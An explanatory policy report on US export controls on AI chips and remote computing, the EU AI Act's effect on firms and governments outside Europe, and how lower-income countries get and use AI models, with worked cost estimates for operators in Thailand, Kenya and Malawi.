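Indonesia can leave its trade agreement with the United States at a month's notice, but it can't opt out of American export controls, which apply to whoever ships the goods and give the receiving government no say. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, has controlled exports of the most powerful AI chips since October 2022, mainly to keep them out of China. The controls now also cover exports to several middle-income countries that host large data centres.

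### A chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its H100, a processor for training and running AI models, in California, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it. Another Taiwanese firm may build the chip into a server and ship the server to Johor, in southern Malaysia, without the finished chip ever entering the United States.

American law covers a Taiwanese firm's shipment of an AI server to Malaysia because of the foreign direct product rule. A chip made abroad falls under American controls if it is powerful enough and was made with certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment was made with them. Almost every advanced chip qualifies because designers depend on American software and factories depend on American machines. If the US Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence for Malaysia, the Taiwanese firm needs one just as an exporter in Texas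 would. A Malaysian company that later sells the server to another Malaysian company may also need one, because the rules cover transfers within a country.

Foreign companies comply because BIS can cut them off from American goods and technology, and TSMC could not run its factories without American equipment.

### The Diffusion Rule of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to extend licensing to the whole world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers:

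- The top tier was the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Their companies could buy chips almost freely.
- The bottom tier was the countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran, plus Macau. They could expect refusals.
- The middle tier was everyone else, from Switzerland and Singapore to Brazil, India and Malawi. Each country had a ceiling on most licensed imports of about 50,000 H100s, or their equivalent, through 2027.

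All 18 allies were high-income, so every lower-income country was in the middle or bottom tier. Individual buyers in the middle tier could still import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Large American cloud companies could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres in middle-tier countries, and the chips in those data centres would not count towards the host country's ceiling.

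The rule also controlled model weights, the trained parameters needed to run a model. It covered only closed-weight models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, so companies could still publish open-weight models without a licence.

Companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). American industry and foreign governments had protested against the rule. It remained in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS removed most of it in November 2026. But BIS kept the worldwide reach that the Diffusion Rule had given to the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

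### From shipping chips to renting them

Since November 2023, a company headquartered in China has needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world (BIS, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore couldn't buy H100s without a licence. It could still rent them from a Malaysian data centre, because BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power is not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

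Congress tried to close the gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House has since passed a revised version despite objections from industry groups and foreign governments, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The administration then issued its own rule without waiting for the Senate, and it took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule's two main parts.

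The United States now also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS considers the risk that chips will be passed on from there higher than normal, and reviews applications case by case. No licence is needed if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier reports the shipments. All of these countries except Singapore are middle-income. Indonesia is on the list even though its unratified trade agreement commits it to align with American export controls.

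A supplier needs a US licence for chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide computing power of more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a large customer between two buildings. The rule also covers chips installed earlier if the operator later starts serving such customers above the limit. Data centres that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt if the operator reports it.

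The American exemption applies to the five-country licence, but an American cloud company that rents computing power to Chinese customers must still stay within the 12 million limit.

### How much computing power the limit allows

TPP multiplies the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, by the length of the numbers it works on, in bits. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

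990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Nvidia usually sells H100s in servers of eight, so the limit is about 95 servers. At an assumed $300,000 each, they would cost $28.5 million, and they would draw about one megawatt, excluding cooling. By the same conversion, the Diffusion Rule's ceiling of 790 million TPP for a country was equivalent to 50,000 H100s.

The limit is a fixed amount of computing power, so it allows fewer chips as chips improve. Nvidia's newer B200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the limit.

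The 12 million limit applies to what a data centre provides to Chinese customers, whatever its total size. A Thai operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company and stay below the limit. But the operator would still have needed a licence to import all 10,000, because they are in Thailand.

### The cost to a local operator

The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) cites a Thai industry source who expects local operators to pay more for chips, wait longer for them and check their customers more thoroughly. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would face the least disruption. The source gives no amounts, but the extra cost can be roughly estimated from assumed prices.

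Suppose an operator in Bangkok buys H100s at $37,500 each, keeps them for four years and rents them out 70 per cent of the time. Each chip then costs $1.53 per hour rented. The operator spends $150,000 on lawyers and systems for checking customers, and $100,000 a year on staff to run them. It pays for the servers in advance, and the six-month wait for a licence costs it 5 per cent of their price in interest. The larger operator in the table had also planned to rent half its chips to Chinese firms. It can rent them only 760 and finds nobody to take the other 264.

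| Extra cost per chip-hour | 256 chips | 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Legal work and customer checks | 9 cents | 1 cent |
| Six-month wait | 8 cents | 8 cents |
| Unrented chips | none | 23 cents |
| Total | 17 cents (11%) | 32 cents (21%) |

An American cloud company in Bangkok avoids the wait for a licence and most of the legal work. It might also lose Chinese customers, but it could more easily fill the chips with other work. A small Thai operator therefore starts with a disadvantage equal to about a tenth of its chip costs, mostly because of fixed costs and delay. For the larger operator, lost customers matter more than the paperwork. A refusal would end the project, and the estimate is otherwise sensitive to the delay, since a licence granted in one month would cost little.

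A university that wants a single server may struggle to find a seller. BIS charges nothing for a license application, but the exporter has to submit it, and a distributor may not bother for a $300,000 sale. Under the Diffusion Rule the university could have used the allowance of 1,700 chips a year, but that seems to have disappeared with most of the rule. The university can still do its research by renting eight H100s from an American cloud company, which then holds its data. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour and half-time use, renting costs about $420,000 over four years, probably more than buying the server for $300,000 and paying for electricity and staff.

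The first effects were much harsher than this estimate suggests. A week after the rule took effect, Nvidia told manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, and reported that banks had put related loans on hold, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). These figures are early, and some of the delayed business may go ahead once licences arrive. But if Nvidia won't ship at all, even buyers who would qualify for a licence can't get servers.

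### Data-centre hosts and poor countries

Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil want large data centres because they bring investment, and much of the computing serves customers abroad. These are the countries that licences and limits on Chinese customers constrain.

Governments of countries that import American AI chips have an interest in policing them, because ignoring smuggling brings in some business but risks the supply of chips to everyone else in the country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and possible penalties include import restrictions and new licence rules, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Malaysia has required permits for the export or transit of high-performance American AI chips since July 2025.

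Most poor countries need far less computing power. A national university in Malawi that bought 64 H100s to train models on local languages would have about 1 million TPP, a twelfth of the 12 million limit. Even this cluster would cost $2.4 million and need steady power and engineers. Malawi, like Kenya and Ghana, is not on any of the country lists that trigger a licence requirement, so the chips could go there without one unless the buyer was a Chinese company. The Diffusion Rule's ceiling of 50,000 H100s would not have limited Malawi either, since that many would cost nearly $1.9 billion.

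Some poor countries need licences because of American foreign policy. The November 2026 rule restored the licence requirements for countries on older American security lists, including Egypt and Pakistan. Sudan, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo are under American arms embargoes, and a hospital in any of them would need a licence for even one H100. Its application would compete for officials' attention with billion-dollar applications from Malaysia.

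The controls could still affect poor countries indirectly. A start-up in Lusaka is more likely to rent computing power from abroad than to own it, so it has fewer suppliers to choose from if Chinese cloud companies can't get American chips. Chinese companies that publish open-weight models also lose access to rented chips.

### How strong the security case is

BIS (2026) says the new rule stops companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. The rule's text also gives a more specific aim, making it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, links this to worries about the use of AI in hacking and designing biological weapons.

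There is good evidence that Chinese companies use American chips abroad. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation that found that giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. Renting this computing power was legal, and Parekh argues that the American government had good reasons for choosing this arrangement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* also describes cloud access as an easy way round the limits on physical exports.

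Smuggling is harder to measure. One firm, SemiAnalysis, estimates from its own data that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, which equals more than a thousand clusters at the 12 million limit. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing chips on. Reports put its deals with Nvidia at $12 billion and say some of the chips may have gone to China, but no court has yet established this. Malaysia's trade ministry is checking whether the company Speedmatrix lawfully re-exported the chips it had brought into the country.

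This evidence supports the limit on serving Chinese customers more strongly than it supports the five-country licence. The limit applies only to the use that worries American officials, wherever it happens, while the licence also covers a Thai bank with no Chinese customers. The reported cases come from Singapore and Malaysia, and none involves Brazil. Supporters of the licence can reply that officials learn where chips are going only if they see every sale, and that American courts can punish an American parent company more easily than a Thai one. But these arguments would also justify exempting foreign buyers who had passed an inspection, as the Diffusion Rule would have done.

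American policy towards China weakens the case further. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made some chips going to China, including Nvidia's H200, eligible for case-by-case approval. The H200 does as many operations a second as the H100 and has more memory. A Chinese company and a Thai hospital can therefore both apply for one, although the Chinese sale carries extra conditions. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that selling H200s to China gives it more high-end chips and makes the controls harder to enforce.

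Lawyers and Asian analysts have other objections. BIS issued the rule without first asking for comments, and will accept them until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier data-centre deals contestable. Singaporean and Malaysian companies have worked with both American and Chinese technology firms. Greg Poling of CSIS expects this to become "progressively harder" until they have to choose, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). The Thai industry source expects some Chinese cloud providers in the country to switch to Chinese chips, which would leave Washington with less control over computing in Thailand than before.

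### The American AI Exports Program

BIS says that the United States also wants the rest of the world to adopt its technology. President Trump set up the American AI Exports Program for this purpose by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips and servers, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for uses such as health care or farming. The Commerce Department selects priority packages, which can then receive federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and technical help. These packages must still comply with export controls.

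The programme could matter more to a poor country than the controls do, because a lack of money is the country's main obstacle. A loan that covered Malawi's 64 chips and the electricity to run them would remove that obstacle. But the order reserves nothing for low-income countries, and the companies propose which countries to sell to. They have more reason to choose Indonesia or Brazil than Malawi.

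In the five countries that now need licences, the programme and the American exemption both favour data centres owned by American companies. A supplier must apply for a licence to sell servers to the Indonesian government, but an American company that owns the servers and sells the government a service needs none, and Washington may help to finance the project. This second arrangement gets Indonesia computing power sooner, but its government then depends on a supplier that the United States can legally order to end the service.

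## The European Union's AI Act outside Europe

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems that reach people in Europe, so it can bind a company in Nairobi or Hanoi that has no office or server in the EU. The Act doesn't cover what such a company sells at home, and no foreign government has to adopt it. But suppliers may sell their European version everywhere, and other governments may copy the law.

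### Selling to Europe from outside

The Act regulates AI mostly by its use. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and school admissions, and AI that works as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Most other systems face few or no requirements. *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) cites a Commission estimate that 85 to 95 per cent of the AI systems on the European market would fall outside the high-risk rules.

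The Act covers a company outside the EU if it sells an AI system there, if it supplies one for use there, or if people in the EU use the system's output. It therefore covers a Kenyan agency that runs screening software in Nairobi and emails a ranked shortlist to a hospital in Hamburg.

It's unclear how far the output rule extends. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024) points out that the recital explaining the rule refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while Article 2 refers only to output that "is used" there. Suppose the agency ranks candidates for a hotel in Nairobi, and the hotel's owners in Frankfurt later use the list. Article 2 binds the agency, even though it never expected anyone in the EU to use the list. A recital can't override an article, so a cautious exporter would specify in its contracts where clients may use the results.

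The high-risk duties have not started yet. An amendment in July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The National Law Review confirms that the December 2027 date applies to AI used in employment.

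### A Kenyan firm with a German client

Suppose a 15-person firm in Nairobi makes software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates, and a German manufacturer wants to start using it in January 2028. The Nairobi firm is the "provider" and has most of the duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the Act, sets them out roughly as follows:

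1. The firm classifies the software. Tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates are on the high-risk list. A tool that only converts CVs into one format could qualify for an exemption, but a tool that profiles people can't, and ranking candidates almost certainly counts as profiling.
2. It looks for foreseeable harms, such as marking down women or older applicants, and tests the software against measures it has set in advance. The data must represent the people and the setting in which the client will use the software, so a model trained only on Kenyan applications would probably need German data.
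3. It writes the technical documentation and the instructions, and makes sure that the software keeps logs and that a person can override its rankings. Small companies may use a simplified form for the documentation.
4. It assesses its own compliance. Hiring software needs no outside inspector, unlike some biometric systems.
5. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark, appoints a representative in the EU and registers the software in an EU database. It must keep the papers for ten years. If the representative concludes that the firm is breaking the rules, it has to resign and tell the authorities.
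6. After the sale, the firm monitors how the software performs, reports serious incidents, and corrects or withdraws the software if it doesn't comply.

The German manufacturer must train and appoint people to oversee the software, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers' representatives and the people affected before using it. If staff in Nairobi can see the applications, the two companies also need the GDPR's contract clauses until Kenya gets its adequacy decision.

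The cost of compliance is very uncertain. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A study done for the proposal estimated that a company starting from nothing would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Both estimates predate the Act's final text.

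This example assumes that each German client pays €30,000 a year for three years, that half of this is left after running costs, and that the representative charges €5,000 a year. Each client would then contribute €45,000 towards compliance. On the Commission's figures, compliance would cost at most about €30,000 over the three years, so one client would be enough. If the firm had to build a quality management system at the study's prices, it would need 10 to 13 clients.

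A small firm should end up nearer the lower figure, because the Act requires a quality system in proportion to the provider's size. But the firm can't be sure, because the technical standards that would show what is enough are late. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July changes, such delays have made the burden "heavier than expected". Fines matter less to a firm this small. For small companies, the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is the lower of €15 million and 3 per cent of yearly turnover, which is €30,000 on a turnover of €1 million.

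The firm could avoid most of the fixed cost by letting a German software company sell the product under its own name. The German company would then be the provider, and the Kenyan firm would mainly have to supply documentation and technical access. In return, the German company would keep the customers and much of the price. European firms can also get public support more easily. King & Spalding's *Reading Between the Lines* describes Commission reports that suggest funding and regulatory support for European suppliers of government AI, while providers outside the EU have to deal with the authorities without such help.

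### One version for everyone, or two

In August 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Siegmann and Anderljung forecast in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that both companies and governments abroad would probably adopt parts of the EU's AI rules. They expected the EU to have more influence than the United States or China.

For companies, the forecast depends on whether they find it cheaper to make one version than two. A chemical manufacturer that leaves a banned ingredient out of its European product needs separate production runs, clean tanks and separate storage. A software company can switch a feature on or off by looking at the customer's country. It will offer everyone the European version only if

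N × c < S

N is the number of customers outside the EU, c is the yearly cost of giving each of them the European features, and S is the yearly cost of maintaining a separate version. If the Nairobi firm has 200 Kenyan clients, and logging and human oversight cost €300 a year for each, extending these features to all of them costs €60,000 a year. A setting that turns the features on only for German clients might cost €10,000 a year to maintain. With that setting, Kenyan job applicants would still benefit from the removal of any bias from the shared model, but not from the logs or human oversight.

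Crum adds that AI applications are easier to separate by country than the social networks and search engines that spread the GDPR's rules. Users can switch AI models without losing contact with anyone, and developers already adapt many smartphone apps to particular countries.

General-purpose models are harder to split into European and non-European versions. Training one takes so much data and computing power that most developers build on a model from one of a few large suppliers, as Almada and Radu note. A supplier might find it too expensive to make a separate model for Europe, and the small developers who use its model can't make their own. Rules about how a company trains and tests a large model are therefore more likely to spread than rules about notices, logs or human oversight. Bans hardly spread at all, because a company can keep selling the banned product in any country that allows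 it.

Company policies so far don't settle whether businesses follow the AI Act outside Europe. The Thomson Reuters Foundation analysed the published policies of 2,973 companies, and 47 per cent of those that cite the Act are based outside the EU, according to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). The United States accounts for more of them than any other non-EU country, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article. The foundation presents the figure as evidence of a Brussels Effect. But an American company with European customers has to deal with the Act anyway, so citing it doesn't show that the company follows it in Brazil or Kenya. The 47 per cent also needs to be compared with the share of all 2,973 companies that are based outside the EU. If that share is well above 47 per cent, companies based outside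 the EU are less likely than EU companies to cite the Act.

Some companies have offered different products in Europe than elsewhere. The Brussels Times reports that American firms responded to earlier digital laws by redesigning only their European services. ITIF writes that companies have withheld or delayed AI services in Europe, although the example it names, Apple's AI tools, concerns the EU's competition law for large platforms. Companies seem unlikely to leave Europe altogether. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive suggested that the company might withdraw because of the Act, but he dropped the threat within a week.

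Siegmann and Anderljung were therefore partly right about companies, since the Act has drawn attention far outside Europe. A stronger test of their prediction will come after December 2027, when providers of high-risk systems have to decide whether to spend money on customers whom the Act doesn't protect. For lower-income countries, separate versions mean fewer safeguards but also fewer delays, because Kenyans, for example, can use a product while Europeans are still waiting for their version.

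### Governments that borrowed from the Act

Several governments have written AI laws that share features with the EU's AI Act but often differ from it in the ways that matter most to the people affected.

| Country | Shared with the EU's Act | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil (bill passed by the Senate, December 2024) | Bans some uses; lists hiring as high-risk | People can contest a high-risk system's decision and ask for a human review; developers must pay for copyrighted works used in training |
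| Vietnam (law passed December 2025) | Classifies systems by risk; high-risk ones need a conformity assessment; foreign suppliers need a local contact | In force since March 2026, with extra time for existing systems |
| Kazakhstan (law signed November 2025) | Classifies systems by risk; bans hidden manipulation and social scoring | Bans reading emotions without consent, while the EU bans it mainly in workplaces and schools |
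| India (guidelines, November 2025) | No binding duties | Relies on existing laws, with voluntary measures for AI |

Kenya published a national AI strategy in March 2025, but the strategy does not bind companies. Kenya's 2019 data protection law already limits decisions made entirely by computer.

These governments had little commercial reason to copy the Act. Under the GDPR, a country with similar rules can hope for an adequacy decision that helps all its exporters. The AI Act has no equivalent, so the Nairobi firm would have to complete the same six steps even if Kenya adopted the Act word for word. An agreement with the EU could let a country's own inspection bodies certify products, but the Act doesn't require outside inspection of hiring software. In the terms used for privacy laws, these are cases of influence or free imitation. American trade agreements that forbid discriminatory digital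 rules also give some governments a reason not to follow European models.

India's case supports this reading. It sells Europe far more software and digital services than Kenya does, so it should be under more pressure to follow the EU. Its government nevertheless concluded that it didn't need a separate AI law for now. Indian companies with European clients will have to comply with the Act, while those that sell only at home won't. In February 2026 India did require online platforms to label AI-generated content, which addresses one visible problem but doesn't affect most AI systems.

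An AI law also needs a regulator with the money and staff to enforce it. The staff must be able to read technical documentation, examine logs and recognise a badly designed test, and few governments have people with these skills. ITIF argues that India's new data protection board would have to supervise about 600 million entities without any state-level offices. Kenya's data regulator has also been badly short of resources. Brazil's bill gives the coordinating role to its existing data protection authority. Elsewhere, a copied law without a working regulator could impose costs on the firms that obey it without affecting the rest.

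### A product-safety law as a model

Almada and Radu object to the content of the rules the EU is exporting. The EU's treaties give it no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act mainly on its power to harmonise the single market. It then used the method it applies to toys and lifts, in which a manufacturer identifies the risks, meets technical requirements and adds a CE mark.

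In product safety, a risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. This definition suits a lift cable better than hiring software that marks down anyone with a gap in their CV. Each rejection is a small harm and may be hard to call a mistake, but together the rejections could shut many mothers out of work. Almada and Radu also worry about who interprets the Act. Its requirements are abstract, so companies and private standards bodies decide what they mean in practice, with little public involvement. Buyers may then treat a CE mark as proof that a system respects people's rights.

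If companies apply the Act everywhere, the Act's narrow approach will spread too. Governments could also copy that approach, though Almada and Radu consider this less likely because other countries aren't bound by the EU's treaties. They describe Brazil's bill as mostly rights-based, and the Senate's version fits that description.

The objection is weaker inside Europe, where the Act leaves the GDPR and consumer and worker protection laws in place and gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. A German job applicant who suspects discrimination can also use employment law. A country without such laws that copied only the AI Act would take on its paperwork without the protections that make up for its gaps.

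Crum expects less copying of the Act because it contains few finished rules. He finds concrete ones mainly in the bans, the public register and the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Most of the rest describes procedures whose details depend on later standards and codes. National authorities supervise high-risk systems while the Commission supervises general-purpose models, and Crum thinks one of these approaches may eventually replace the other. He therefore sees the Act as an experiment from which the EU and others will learn.

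The July 2026 amendment, which came a year after his article, fits his account well. The EU postponed its main duties, simplified the paperwork for small firms and banned AI apps that make fake nude images of real people. The delay also creates a problem for countries that followed the EU early. Vietnam's law took effect 21 months before the EU's rules on listed high-risk uses are due to apply, so its officials can't yet learn from European enforcement. Even when other countries have results, a government with few experts may find it hard to compare them.

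### The evidence on cost

ITIF wants lower-income countries to agree on flexible rules with their neighbours instead of copying the AI Act wholesale. It bases its case on the cost of compliance, and most of its figures are about the GDPR. It cites estimates that the GDPR cut European firms' profits by an average of 8.1 per cent, with small firms hit hardest, and that medium-sized companies each spent nearly $3 million on compliance in 2017 and 2018. In Brazil, the number of Western firms selling privacy technology rose from none to 17, compared with 4 domestic ones. ITIF takes this as a sign that European-style rules favour foreign suppliers.

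These figures are a poor guide to the AI Act because the GDPR applies to almost every company that keeps customer records, while the Act's expensive duties cover a small share of AI systems. The Brazilian count also shows that companies there had more suppliers to choose from, which may have lowered their costs. The Nairobi example suggests a narrower problem, that fixed costs can exclude a small firm with only a few European clients, whatever the average firm pays.

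ITIF's warning is more convincing when applied to governments that are thinking of copying the high-risk rules for their own markets. A Kenyan start-up with only Kenyan clients would then face those fixed costs too, and its clients would pay much less than a German manufacturer would. The bans and the duty to disclose AI would cost it little, and a small regulator could check compliance without reading technical files. Countries that want to borrow from the Act could start with those two parts and wait for the European standards before deciding on the rest.

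## Which AI systems lower-income countries can get and use

The AI Act covers what companies sell in Europe, so it doesn't determine which AI systems people in Malawi can use. That depends partly on American and Chinese policy and on the companies that own the models. For most Malawians, income, electricity and internet access matter more.

### A developer in Lilongwe

A developer in Malawi who wants to use a leading American model to answer farmers' questions in Chichewa, the country's main local language, first needs a provider that serves Malawi. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish lists of the countries they serve. Anthropic lists countries separately for its chat app and its paid programming interface for developers, and tbreak found the United Arab Emirates on both lists. The two companies serve most of Africa but have long excluded China, Russia,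 Iran and North Korea. American sanctions explain some of these exclusions, but the companies themselves chose to exclude China. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred firms anywhere that are more than half owned by companies from countries it doesn't serve, so a mine in Africa with a Chinese majority owner can't use Claude even if neighbouring businesses can.

The developer then has to open an account and pay. Providers commonly ask for a phone number, and some want an identity document before they open their most advanced models to developers. She also needs a bank card that works abroad, because the company has chosen to accept cards but not mobile money, which is often more common than cards in her region. The free chat apps don't require payment, but she can't build a service on them.

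The price depends on how people use the model. Average income in Malawi is roughly $50 a month, so a standard $20 subscription would take 40 per cent of it, compared with about 0.3 per cent in the United States. Developers pay by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than an English word. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it charged $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. If a question and its answer take 500 tokens each, one exchange costs

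500 × $10/1,000,000 + 500 × $50/1,000,000 = $0.03

Answering one question a week for each of a thousand farmers would cost $1,560 a year, or $1.56 per farmer. Models usually break text in less common languages into more tokens, so the bill might double in Chichewa, but a small charity could still pay it. An office task that a model does by itself costs $15 if it uses a million tokens of input and 100,000 of output, which is almost a third of a Malawian's monthly income.

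Companies can choose to lower prices for poorer markets. In 2025 OpenAI introduced a plan in India at 399 rupees a month, about a fifth of its standard price there.

### Limited releases of the strongest models

In 2026, organisations could not buy early access to the AI models that were best at cybersecurity. These models can find weaknesses in software, which helps both the people who repair it and the people who attack it. Anthropic gave its Mythos models to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders, which it extended in June 2026 to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries. The American government also began to decide who could use new models.

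| Model | Who could use it | Who set the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers | Anthropic, working with the US government |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | The public, then nobody from 12 to 30 June | The US government |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | About 20 companies | The US government, which approved each one |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, now | Vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists | Anthropic |

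Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Anthropic lifted some safeguards in Mythos. On 12 June the US government put both under export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. The government feared that users could get round the models' safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). It never published the order (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government ended the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

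OpenAI had to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with the companies in the table (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). The US government lifted those limits in July.

A service in Lilongwe that ran on Fable 5 would have lost its model for 19 days, without warning. Americans lost it too, but only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. A provider that checked identity documents could have obeyed the order by cutting off only foreigners. An order like this can end a service overnight, whereas an export control on chips leaves a country with the chips it already has.

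The limits on Mythos are easier to justify, and some of the benefit reaches countries with no organisation in the programme. If a defender finds a flaw in a widely used operating system and the maker fixes it, a bank in Malawi is safer once it installs the update. But nobody in the programme is likely to examine software that only Malawian banks or ministries use. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites security teams to apply for access, so a Malawian bank could apply.

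### Running a model on local hardware

The developer could avoid accounts and sudden suspensions by downloading an open-weight model, but she would need enough memory to hold its parameters:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, takes up 4 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop. A model that small may write poor Chichewa, so a developer building a tool for Chichewa-speaking farmers would have to test it with them. The strongest open-weight models are much larger. Kimi K2, which the Beijing company Moonshot published in 2025, has about a trillion parameters and would take up 500 gigabytes at the same compression. That is more than six H100 chips can hold, so she would need a server with eight. The server's price and electricity use would probably stop her before any American chip rule did.

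Renting helps only if other customers share the server. At $3 per chip-hour, the server costs $24 an hour. If it produces 2,000 tokens a second, a million tokens cost $3.33 when the server is always busy and $33 when it is busy a tenth of the time. A year of answers to the thousand farmers comes to 26 million tokens, which the server could produce in less than four hours. The developer would do better to buy answers from a company that hosts the same open-weight model for thousands of customers.

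Few of those companies have their machines in Africa. Researchers at the University of Oxford counted 32 countries with AI data centres in 2025. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of the centres that other organisations used for AI. Companies put data centres where they expected customers, power and capital, and most of this pattern predates the American limits on data centres abroad. A Malawian service can still use a server in another country, but it then depends on that country's laws and on the server's owner.

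### How many people use AI

Since 2025, Microsoft has published the most widely used measure of how far AI capabilities have spread. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, one that produces text, images or other content, during the reporting period. Microsoft bases the estimate on usage data from its own products, adjusted for differences between countries. The latest edition covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026).

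Microsoft divides the world into a Global North and a Global South, roughly the developed and developing countries. The figures below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), except those for the second quarter of 2026, which come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

| Period | North | South | Gap in percentage points | North ÷ South |
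|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between the global North and South, which Microsoft describes as widening, has grown in percentage points. The ratio has hardly changed because use has grown at almost the same rate in both. At the latest quarter's pace, the South would need about four years to reach the North's present level.

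Anthropic's narrower index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A country with 1 per cent of the working-age people and 0.2 per cent of the use scores 0.2. In Anthropic's 2025 data, Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. By March 2026 India still scored only 0.28 and ranked 98th of 116 countries, according to Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage* (2026).

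*India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) reports that Anthropic found no evidence that countries with low Claude use were catching up. Anthropic also found that coursework was the most common use in the poorest countries. Anthropic (2026) classified conversations by having Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts.

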